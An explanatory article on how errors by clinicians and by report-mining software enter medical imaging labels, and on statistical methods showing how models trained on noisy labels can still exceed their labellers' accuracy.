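# How clinicians' diagnostic limits shape AI trained on their labels

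## How a clinician's judgement becomes training data

Diagnostic AI systems estimate whether a disease is present from an X-ray, a scan, a tissue slide or a patient's record. Most learn to do this through supervised training, in which developers give the model thousands of past cases, each paired with the answer it should produce, called a label. For example, the label "pneumothorax present" means that air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Medical labels usually come from a clinician, who either labelled the cases for training or wrote a report on them years earlier for other reasons.

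Clinicians overlook things, misjudge things and disagree with each other, so their labels contain mistakes. Some kinds of mistake limit the finished model much more than others. The easiest way to see the different kinds is to follow a single case from the patient to the label.

### One chest X-ray

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a suitable case from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The patient had Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and had developed a fever. The doctors wanted to know whether it was pneumonia. A radiologist looked at the film, saw clear lungs and a bulky shadow in the middle of the chest that fitted the known lymphoma, and closed the report with the words "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". (Consolidation is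 lung tissue that has filled with fluid or pus.)

The dataset's 227,835 reports were too many to label by hand, so its makers used a program called the CheXpert labeller, which comes from a similar Stanford collection, also called CheXpert. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes how it works. The program searches each report's closing summary for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up. It uses grammar-parsing tools to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and counts any mention it can't classify as positive. It then combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 findings, leaving a finding blank if the report doesn't mention it. For the feverish patient, it returned "pneumonia" and a lung lesion. The words "no" and "pneumonia" are at opposite ends of the radiologist's sentence,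 so the program may have failed to connect them and counted pneumonia as positive by default.

Training starts once every film has its labels. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a film's pixels and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. A formula called the loss turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy. If the model gives pneumonia a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the label is positive and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is negative. After each small batch of films, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and it goes through the whole collection many times.

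Suppose a half-trained model gives the lymphoma patient a 5 percent chance of pneumonia. That is a good answer according to the radiologist's report, and with a correct label the penalty would be about 0.05. With the label the software produced, the penalty is 3.0, about sixty times as much, so the training program changes the weights to make the model score similar films higher for pneumonia. The calculation uses only the score and the label, not the patient's condition or the radiologist's actual opinion.

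### Where error enters

Mistakes can enter at five points between the patient and the label. The disease may not show on the image. The clinician who reads the image may overlook the disease or mistake it for something else. The report may leave it out. And the software that extracts the label may misread the report, as it did here.

Even in retrospect, it is hard to tell whether a radiologist overlooked a cancer or could not have seen it. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) examined 729 breast cancers from the Australian screening programme. In each case, two radiologists had read an earlier mammogram as normal. Specialists reviewed those earlier images and judged that 24.8 percent of the cancers had been visible and missed. The rest had left only signs too slight to act on, or nothing the specialists could find even with the pathology report.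 Hindsight affects such judgements. In a similar 1993 study, listed in the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reviewers found evidence of cancer on 41 percent of the earlier mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75 percent when they knew of the later diagnosis.

Clinicians seem to overlook abnormalities more often than they misjudge them. Touyz, MacKenzine and colleagues (2018), in *Proceedings of the International Cancer Imaging Society (ICIS) 18th Annual Teaching Course*, classed 51 chest X-ray errors discussed at a British hospital's review meetings. More than 60 percent were errors of perception, 29 percent of reasoning and 8 percent of communication. Colleagues had chosen to refer these cases, and more than half involved a primary cancer, so the proportions may not hold for everyday mistakes.

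A radiologist can leave a finding out of a report without making an error. Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and that doctor often knows the patient. If an abnormal X-ray looks the same as last week's, the report may read only "no interval change". Text-mining software can then wrongly label the X-ray "no findings", as *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* points out.

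### Measuring a reader or a model

Any statement about accuracy depends on a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct, and those answers may themselves be wrong. *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020) used a fairly strong standard for breast screening in Stockholm, counting a cancer as present if pathology confirmed it within 12 months of the mammogram. The study covered 110 radiologists and nearly 1.2 million examinations, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation*.

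| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist flagged the mammogram | 3,514 | 41,969 |
| Radiologist passed it as normal | 1,209 | 1,138,619 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased. Here it is 3,514 of 4,723, or 74 percent, though Salim and colleagues report 73 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy, here 96 percent.

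A model returns a score, so its developers must choose a cut-off above which the score counts as "disease". A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance without a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

When there are no pathology results to check labels against, researchers often measure how much readers agree with each other. Percent agreement makes readers look more consistent than they are when a disease is rare. If two readers each find pneumonia on 10 of 100 films, but only 5 of those films are the same, they still agree on 90 films because both readers call 85 negative. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).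 Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### How often readers are wrong

The most familiar error rate for radiology is 3 to 5 percent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes this rate to the radiologist Leonard Berlin, and the widely repeated total of 40 million errors a year comes from applying 4 percent to a billion imaging studies. Knowable Magazine (2026) gives the same rate and total. Berlin's average error rate for retrospective studies, in which researchers re-examine old images, is 30 percent.

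The larger number goes back to work by the American radiologist Leo Henry Garland in 1949, and later sources report it differently. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* says that radiologists erred on 33 percent of positive films, meaning those that showed an abnormality, when a group of experts set the right answer. Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years* says that experienced radiologists missed important findings in about 30 percent of chest radiographs, without mentioning positive films, and quotes the radiologist Michael Bruno saying that the rate is the same today. *Let us talk about mistakes* dates the work to 1959 and gives 30 percent as the rate at which readers disagreed with each other, alongside 21 percent for readers who disagreed with themselves. A reader who errs on a third of abnormal films is doing far better than one who errs on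 a third of all films, and the version with positive films is the one that fits an everyday rate of 4 percent.

The Stockholm table shows why the two can both be true. Radiologists got only 3.6 percent of all readings wrong but missed 26 percent of the cancers. Healthy examinations outnumbered cancers by 250 to 1, so a reader who gets nearly all the healthy ones right will have a low overall error rate, however many cancers they miss.

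Measured error rates also depend on follow-up time and on what counts as an error, so a rate is hard to interpret unless both are stated. A screening study can count only the cancers found at screening, or it can add interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader had flagged 85.3 percent of the 1,479 cancers found at screening. When the 562 interval cancers are included, the figure drops to 63.7 percent. The definition of error can change the rate just as much. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* compares trainees' overnight readings of 993 CT and MRI examinations with consultants' readings. Of the trainees' readings, 14.5 percent differed in some way, 5.6 percent differed enough to alter treatment, and 1.8 percent contained a major discrepancy.

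Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Jiang and colleagues, citing the Stockholm study, put sensitivity at 73 percent for a single reader and 85 percent for double reading with consensus discussion. The gain was smaller in the Copenhagen region, where *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) reports 65.6 and 61.6 percent for the two readers separately and 72.0 percent after consensus. Double reading helps but still misses many cancers. Individual readers also vary widely. Among Stockholm's high-volume radiologists, average sensitivity ranged from 63 percent in the lowest quarter to 84 percent in the highest, and for basal cancers, one molecular subtype, from 53 to 89 percent.

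If the Stockholm readings were used as training labels, they would be fairly accurate for "no cancer" but very poor for "cancer". Only about 1 in 940 of the mammograms marked normal would be wrong, though those few would include a quarter of all the cancers. About 12 in 13 of the flagged mammograms would show no cancer, since a flag at screening only means the mammogram needs a closer look.

### Auditing the labels

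Much of the research in this field depends on public chest X-ray collections, whose labels combine mistakes by the labelling software with those of the readers. Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to check the labels on a sample of 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each sample had 20 films for each of six labels: no finding, lung cancer, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumonia and pneumothorax. The radiologists marked each label "agree" or "disagree" and proposed another where they disagreed. The two radiologists agreed with 52 and 59 percent of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49 and 50 percent of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was highest for "no finding", at 75 to 85 percent, compared with 15 to 45 percent for pneumonia and 20 to 40 percent for pneumothorax.

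Those totals need some care because the sample was stratified. It held as many films labelled pneumothorax as films labelled normal, although normal films are far more common in the collections. Weighting each class by its share of the images that Rafferty and Rajan used elsewhere in their study raises agreement to roughly 69 and 73 percent on MIMIC-CXR, and 55 and 57 percent on CheXpert. This correction is rough, because each class's agreement figure comes from only 20 films and the researchers had already reduced the number of images in the more common classes. The lung cancer result (15 to 40 percent) is also lower than it should be, because the researchers renamed a label that was originally "lung lesion". A radiologist who sees a harmless nodule would accept "lung lesion" but reject "lung cancer".

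To trace the errors, Rafferty and Rajan checked the written report wherever at least one radiologist had rejected a label. The report matched the radiologists' view in 64 of 70 cases on CheXpert and 61 of 71 on MIMIC-CXR, although the published breakdown for MIMIC-CXR adds up to 74, so the exact share is uncertain. In most of these cases, the clinician who first read the film was right, according to the experts, and the software had extracted the wrong label from the report. Better text-mining would remove these errors without anyone becoming a better radiologist. It would not resolve the disagreements between the two experts, who split on about one in five films. In nearly all of those, one expert accepted the disease label and the other saw nothing wrong or could not make the disease out.

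Language models have since taken over extracting labels from reports, and experts still object to many of the labels. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and a smaller model to extract labels for 1,000 chest X-rays, and three chest radiologists from a pool of 17 judged each X-ray's set of labels. For 61.9 percent of the X-rays, the majority did not fully agree with the set. The test was strict, because a single doubtful label was enough to withhold full agreement and 700 of the X-rays had two or more labels. The radiologists also saw the X-ray without the report, so some of their objections are probably disagreements with the original radiologist.

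### When readers disagree with each other

Annotators disagree more about some diseases than others. In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) used the 500 films of the CheXpert test set, on which eight annotators had each marked 14 findings. They drew simulated panels from the eight and compared the "gold" labels each panel would produce. Agreement was high for pneumothorax but low for pneumonia, so the "gold" label for pneumonia depends heavily on who is on the panel.

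Agreement between annotators depends partly on the disease. A pneumothorax is visible on the film as an edge of lung with air beyond it. Pneumonia is an interpretation that a doctor would normally reach using the patient's temperature, cough and blood tests as well, but the annotators had only the image. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays twice. Agreement was higher for descriptive labels than for interpretive ones, particularly among the less experienced radiologists. But Wei and colleagues found the lowest kappa, 0.48, for airspace opacity, even though that label is highly descriptive. Nine other findings had kappas above 0.7.

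Abdalla and Fine found high agreement on pneumothorax when they compared readers with readers, whereas the label did very badly in Rafferty and Rajan's audit, which compared readers with software. These results are compatible because a finding that radiologists recognise reliably can still have poor labels if reports often include the phrase "no pneumothorax" and the software often misreads the "no".

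Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a compact way to write all this down. They treat a label as a measurement. The label that reader *i* gives case *j* on occasion *t* is

label = μ*j* + β*j* + ρ*i* + σ*ijt*

where μ is the truth about the case, β the error that comes from the case being difficult, ρ the reader's standing habits and σ the accidents of the moment, such as fatigue. Ask another reader, and ρ and σ change. The β term stays, because it belongs to the film. Errors that readers make independently and errors that they share therefore have very different prospects in training.

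### Three meanings of a ceiling

People often say that a model is only as good as its labels, and Chew and colleagues open with a version of this phrase. The phrase combines at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a model cannot make fewer mistakes in total than the clinicians who labelled its data.

Another claim is that a model copies its labellers' errors. This can be true even if the model is more accurate on average than every one of them, because it might still miss the one type of tumour that all of them miss.

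The last is that nobody can show a model to be better than its labellers, because of how models are tested. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that a high score shows that a model agrees, on average, with a particular consensus on a particular sample. If the consensus is wrong about a case, a model that gets it right is marked wrong. A model that gave the feverish lymphoma patient a low score for pneumonia would agree with the radiologist who read the film, but a test that used the dataset's own label would record a missed pneumonia.

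## How a model can be more accurate than the clinicians who labelled its data

People who believe that a model cannot outperform its labellers often set the limit at the rate at which two readers agree with each other. If two radiologists agree on 70 percent of films, they reason, a model cannot be more than 70 percent accurate. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of this view from research on language processing. One describes agreement figures as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six gave a source for the view, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one. The view was still common in 2023, when *Consistency is Key* noted that agreement "frequently serves as an upper bound for model performance".

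Treating agreement between annotators as a ceiling costs money and makes models less accurate. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a team that paid for new word-similarity annotations because models had reached the level of human agreement on the existing tests, which the team therefore considered exhausted. In medicine, where the annotators are specialists, a developer who stops when a model reaches the agreement rate may abandon labels that could still improve it considerably.

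### Why agreement is not a cap

Suppose two readers answer a yes-or-no question about each film. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which comes to 68 percent of films. A perfect model agrees with a reader exactly when that reader is right, so it agrees with each of them on 80 percent of films, 12 points above the supposed limit of 68 percent.

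The same reasoning gives a general formula. If each reader has accuracy *a* and the model has accuracy *m*, and all the errors are independent, then

reader–reader agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

model–reader agreement = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)

The model's agreement with a reader minus the readers' agreement with each other is (*m* − *a*)(2*a* − 1). The second factor is positive if the readers do better than a coin toss, so the model agrees with them more than they agree with each other exactly when it is more accurate than they are. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would agree with each of the two readers on 74 percent of films. Even after correcting for chance, the readers' agreement with each other does not cap the model's agreement with them. If half the films show disease, the two readers have a kappa of 0.36 with each other, and a perfect model has a kappa of 0.60 with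 either.

The readers' errors in this example limit the model's measured score rather than its accuracy. A perfect model graded against one of these readers would score 80 percent, because the reader's answers are wrong in the other 20 percent of cases.

### How training averages out random errors

The formula shows that a model could beat its labellers, and the cross-entropy loss explains how it could do so from labels that are wrong a fifth of the time. If 100 films look alike and all show a pneumothorax, but random slips have left 20 of them labelled negative, the total penalty on the group is lowest when the model gives each film a score of 0.8, the share of positive labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model then calls all 100 films positive and is right every time, although only 80 of the labels were right.

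More generally, let *q* be the true probability that a film with a certain appearance shows the disease, and let each label flip to the wrong answer with probability *r*. A positive label can come from a diseased film with a correct label, which has probability *q*(1 − *r*), or from a healthy film with a wrong one, which has probability (1 − *q*)*r*. Together these make

observed probability = (1 − 2*r*)*q* + *r*

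If *q* is one half, the observed probability is also one half for any *r*. Otherwise, as long as *r* is below one half, the observed probability is on the same side of one half as *q*. A model that learns the observed probabilities perfectly will therefore make the same yes-or-no decisions as one trained on correct labels.

When *r* is 0.2, the scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of from 0 to 1. The films keep their order, so the AUC does not change, but the score is no longer the probability of disease, and any cut-off other than one half has to move. A hospital that wants to flag every film with at least a 5 percent chance of disease would need a cut-off of 0.23.

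Real readers rarely err equally in both directions. The Stockholm radiologists missed 26 percent of cancers but flagged only 3.6 percent of healthy examinations. If those errors had been random, a model trained on their labels would still rank the films in the same order, but a cut-off of 0.5 would correspond to a true cancer probability of about 66 percent. The model would classify many cancers as normal until its developers lowered the cut-off.

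When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can tolerate an even larger share of wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks approach the best accuracy the images allow as the data grow without limit, provided that fewer than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels are wrong, where *K* is the number of possible answers. That fraction is one half for a yes-or-no question and 80 percent for a five-point scale. The threshold is so high because the proof assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers, so the right answer can remain the most common label even when most labels are wrong.

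Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known. They corrupted the labels once, before training, so that the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels. The best network misread 1.01 percent of new digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29 percent when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23 percent when 80 percent were wrong.

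These results depend on the network learning what similar images have in common. A large network can instead memorise the label of every training image, and memorising the wrong labels teaches it nothing useful about new images. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary network began memorising very quickly when the labels were poor. Developers usually decide when to stop training by tracking the model's accuracy on cases they have held back.

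### The cost in extra data

Random label errors make it harder to tell a good rule from a bad one. Angluin and Laird (1988) calculated by how much in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. If a share *r* of the labels is wrong, the correct rule disagrees with the labels on a share *r* of cases. A rule that errs on a share *d* of cases disagrees with them on *r* + *d*(1 − 2*r*). The random errors therefore shrink the gap between the two rules from *d* to *d*(1 − 2*r*).

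With 20 percent of labels wrong, the gap shrinks to 60 percent of its original size. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of cases, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many cases (1/0.6²) to see the gap equally clearly. With 40 percent wrong, the multiple is 25, and at 50 percent the gap disappears, so no amount of data is enough.

Guan and colleagues also estimated how many extra labels are needed to make up for wrong ones, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reveals about the truth. For the digits with 80 percent wrong labels, they calculated that 60,000 labels should be worth about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. By the same calculation, one correct label is worth about 3.6 noisy ones for a yes-or-no question where half the cases are diseased and 20 percent of the labels are wrong.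 So clinicians who are right 80 percent of the time may have to label three or four times as many films as perfect labellers would.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested much higher levels of noise by adding randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a network trained with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one still identified more than 90 percent of new digits correctly. But the number of correct labels it needed to reach 90 percent accuracy rose with the noise, from 2,000 with 10 random labels per correct one to 10,000 with 50.

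In that study, Rolnick and colleagues also made the wrong labels more likely to be the digits that a network most easily confuses with the right one. Performance hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. In all of these experiments, the chance of an error depended at most on which digit the image showed, not on how clearly it was written. A radiologist's chance of missing a tumour, however, does depend on how the tumour looks.

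The pattern of the errors therefore matters more than their number. Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with errors that an adversary places wherever they do the most harm. A learner can tolerate random errors in nearly half the labels. They report that no learner is guaranteed an error rate below the share of examples that an adversary controls.

### Simulations and real systems

Richie and colleagues tested the agreement cap by simulating two annotators who gave yes-or-no answers to cases, each described by a single number. Both annotators were more likely to answer yes when the number was higher, and they answered almost at random near the middle of the range. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. A simple statistical model trained on the combined labels then predicted the test cases.

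Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and about 0.35. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it always gave the likelier answer, while their answers varied by chance.

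In a second round, the researchers made the conditions harder for the model. They gave the two annotators different thresholds for saying yes, varied how consistent they were, made some of the models inconsistent too, and let the annotators use a second piece of information that the model never received. The model did better than the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. In the other eight, the annotators always had the extra information, and in seven of those the model's answers were also partly random. Different thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

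Those defeats are relevant to medicine. A doctor who knows about the patient's fever and cough has information that a model trained only on the X-ray lacks, and two such doctors can agree for reasons the model cannot learn. The simulation also has no right answer apart from the annotators' tendencies. It disproves the agreement cap, but a compromise between two annotators' thresholds may not be the correct threshold.

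Real systems have also scored above annotator agreement, the supposed cap. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers, including programs that identified heart attacks from health records and named entities in clinical notes. Among these, the median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Because the search targeted such systems, the count does not show how common they are, and most of the other systems in the analysis scored well below agreement, with a median of 0.59. Scores and agreement also rose together, both in systems that beat agreement and in those that did not. Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation, along with the weakness of older models, made agreement look like a cap.

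A heart-imaging study shows this averaging in labels from one person. Zhang, Hann and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, trained a network to spot heart MRI maps spoiled by the patient's movement. An experienced operator had scored six segments of the heart muscle on each of 2,568 maps. The network matched the operator on all six segments in 79 percent of the test maps, which were not used in training.

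A second reader rescored the other 21 percent without seeing the earlier scores. On these maps, the second reader agreed with the network on 83.0 percent of scores and with the first operator on 61.2 percent. The network and the operator agreed on 47.1 percent. If all three figures cover the same scores, the second reader agreed with the network in about seven out of ten cases where it and the operator differed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the operator's errors to lapses of attention during a long, repetitive task.

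The second reader knew that these maps were disputed and had far fewer to score, so the comparison between the two readers was not fair. The task was also to judge image quality, not to diagnose disease. Still, the network was trained only on this operator's labels and seems to have learned the operator's usual rule without the occasional mistakes. It would also have learned any habit that the operator applied to every map. Training on one reader's labels can average out occasional mistakes, but averaging out personal habits takes several readers whose habits differ.

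*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces this idea to 1970 work by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, which found that a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions could predict new cases better than the experts could.

### Several readers per case

Developers can do some of the averaging before training by having several readers label each case and taking the majority answer. If three independent readers are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 percent, so the majority is right on 89.6 percent. With five such readers, the majority is right on 94.2 percent. Voting lowers accuracy when readers are wrong more often than not. If three readers are each right on 40 percent of cases, the majority is right on only 35 percent.

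When films are unlimited, labelling each one once can be a better use of readers' time than having several readers vote on it. With a budget for 3,000 readings, a developer could have one reader label each of 3,000 films or three readers label each of 1,000. By the mutual-information measure, the 3,000 single labels carry about 60 percent more information than the 1,000 majority votes. Repeated reading makes more sense when films are scarce or when the labels will serve as test answers, since a test depends on each answer being right.

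Adjudication replaces the vote with a discussion or a senior reader's decision. For their test set, Guan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade all 3,547 images and discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three independent readers who are each right 80 percent of the time would disagree on 48 percent of yes-or-no cases. If every discussion ended with the right answer, the final labels would be 99.2 percent accurate. The remaining errors would be the 0.8 percent of cases that all three readers got wrong, which would not be discussed because the readers agreed. The most senior or most confident reader may also decide the outcome of a discussion.

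### Estimating each reader's error rate

A majority vote gives every reader the same weight. If one reader is right 95 percent of the time and the other two are right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right on 82 percent of cases, which is worse than the best reader alone. Without an answer key, the developer does not know which reader should get more weight.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true answer is unavailable. Their method alternates between guessing the answers and grading the readers:

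1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each case's answer.
2. Estimate each reader's error rates as if the current guesses were correct.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting a case with a 70 percent chance of disease as 0.7 of a diseased case and 0.3 of a healthy one, until the numbers stop changing.

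*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model behind these steps. Each reader's error rates are held in a confusion matrix, a table of the chance of each reading for each true answer. In step 3, the probability of an answer is proportional to its overall frequency multiplied by each reader's chance of giving their actual reading if that answer were true.

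Suppose readers A, B and C label 200 films, half of them diseased, and each reader errs equally often on diseased and healthy films. A single accuracy figure can then replace each reader's confusion matrix. All three agree on 94 films. A disagrees with the other two on 22, B on 42 and C on 42. Treating the majority label as correct gives first accuracy estimates of 89 percent for A and 79 percent for B and C.

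When A disagrees with the other two on a film, the majority is right if only A erred, which has a probability of 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. The majority is wrong if A was right and both of the others erred, which has a probability of 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. The chance that the majority is right on this film is therefore 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.039), or 64 percent, compared with the 100 percent assumed in majority voting.

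| Readings | Films | Chance that the majority is right: at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| A differs from B and C | 22 | 100% | 64% | 50% | 22% |
| B or C differs from the others | 84 | 100% | 89% | 88% | 95% |

The estimates settle at 95 percent accuracy for A and 70 percent for B and C, and the method now uses A's label on the 22 films where B and C both disagree with A. If the estimates are right, 95 percent of the final labels are correct, compared with 89 percent for the majority vote. The method infers A's accuracy entirely from how often the readers agree. If the readers' errors are independent, the one who agrees most with the others is the most accurate. A agrees with each of B and C on 136 films, while B and C agree with each other on only 116.

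Dawid and Skene call their algorithm a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates, and the table confirms that it is slow. The algorithm also often estimates an error rate at exactly 0 or 1, a weakness that Pullin and colleagues point out. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that readers are right about 60 percent of the time. It also offers a later version of the model, which Paun and colleagues introduced in 2018. This version treats the readers as members of a group, so the estimate for a reader with few labels can also draw on the other readers' labels.

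### Networks that learn each reader's errors

Dawid and Skene's method uses the readings but not the images. Later researchers built a model of the readers' error patterns into the network, so that it could compare how different readers read similar images even if no two readers had read the same image.

Guan and colleagues applied this to diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Ophthalmologists grade it on a five-point scale from photographs of the back of the eye. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor who graded an image twice gave the same grade 70.7 percent of the time. The training set had 126,522 images, and most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of them.

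Guan and colleagues trained their network to predict the doctors' individual opinions rather than the average opinion, which is the usual target. The network had 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the rest together. The outputs shared image-processing layers, but training on an image adjusted only the outputs of the doctors who had graded it. For a new image, the network averaged the 31 predictions. In a second stage of training, it learned how much weight to give each one.

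| Method of training | Five-grade error on the adjudicated test set |
|---|---|
| Predict the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Same network, with labels re-estimated by a method related to Dawid and Skene's | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor and average the predictions | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor and learn the weights | 20.58% |

Modelling the doctors individually removed about one error in seven, and letting the weights vary from image to image did not help further. The best network was right on 79 percent of the test images, well above the 55.4 percent agreement between doctors, but the two figures come from different images and specialists supplied the test answers. Guan and colleagues did not test the individual doctors on the same images, so the result shows a better way to train on their grades but not that the network is more accurate than they are. The weights also come from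 how well the simulated doctors predict other doctors' opinions, so a mistake that most of the doctors make would look like skill.

Tanno and colleagues estimated the true answer and the readers' errors together. Their network predicts the probability of each true answer from the image. It multiplies that prediction by a reader's confusion matrix to predict the label that reader would give, and training compares this with the reader's actual label. However, an accurate network with careless readers can fit the labels as well as an inaccurate network with careful ones. Tanno and colleagues therefore penalized high estimates of reader accuracy, so that training attributes as much of the disagreement as possible to reader error. They proved that this finds the true confusion matrices if the network fits the labels well and if, on average across readers, each label is more likely on images of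 its own class than on images of any other class.

They first tested the method on everyday photographs with four simulated annotators, who were right 45 percent of the time on average. When all four had labelled every image, an ordinary network trained on the majority vote reached 52 percent accuracy and the new method reached 81 percent. With one label per image, the figures were 36 and 78 percent. Guan and colleagues' weighted network scored about 60 percent with four labels per image and about 58 percent with one, so weighting the annotators was much less effective here than estimating which mistakes each one makes.

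In the medical test, the network had to sort heart ultrasound images into six standard views. Six sonographers and two non-experts labelled the training images. The method distinguished the experts from the non-experts without being told the right answers, identified two views that even an expert tended to confuse, and was more accurate than the methods it was compared with. However, Tanno and colleagues established true answers only for images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed, which probably left out many of the hardest ones.

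### Certifying a model from agreement alone

Xu and colleagues developed a method that can show, without an answer key, that a model is more accurate than its human annotators. It sets an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each has accuracy *a*, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least *a*² of the time. Human accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of agreement. The two readers from the start of this section agree on 68 percent of films, so their accuracy can be at most 82.5 percent, and it is actually 80 percent. For a group whose members differ in skill, Xu and colleagues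 give a higher limit, which counts each person as agreeing perfectly with themselves. For three readers who agree with one another on 68 percent of films, this limit is 88.7 percent.

The rate at which the model agrees with the annotators' combined answer, such as a majority vote, is a lower limit on its accuracy if, whenever the combined answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. A perfect model would agree with the majority vote of the three readers on 89.6 percent of films, so it would pass even the stricter test. A model with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors would agree with the vote on only 82 percent and fail both versions of the test, although it is much more accurate than any of the three readers. If the assumptions hold, passing is therefore strong evidence that a model is more accurate than the readers, but failing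 is only weak evidence that it is not.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to language tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best model scored 91.9 percent, above the stricter limit of 90.4 percent for the average annotator. With 10,000 test examples, they put the confidence that the model was better at above 99.9 percent. On a two-way test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1 percent against a limit of 96.0, but with only 1,821 examples the confidence was 62 percent. No model exceeded the limit on a five-way version of the same test. They advise anyone using the method to check its assumptions against a small set of true answers, which in medicine could come from biopsies.

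### The assumption of independent errors

The calculations for voting, and the methods that estimate each reader's error rates, assume that readers err independently given the truth about a case. Among diseased films, for example, one reader's miss must not make another reader's miss more likely. Training on single labels requires a similar condition, that wrong labels are not concentrated among films that look alike. When readers share errors, the human limit of Xu and colleagues still holds because the readers only agree more, but the model's limit can fail because a model trained on their labels may repeat the mistakes in their combined answer.

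Tanno and colleagues assume that each annotator has the same error rates on easy and difficult images. They acknowledge that this is doubtful, because most disagreement between annotators arises in difficult cases.

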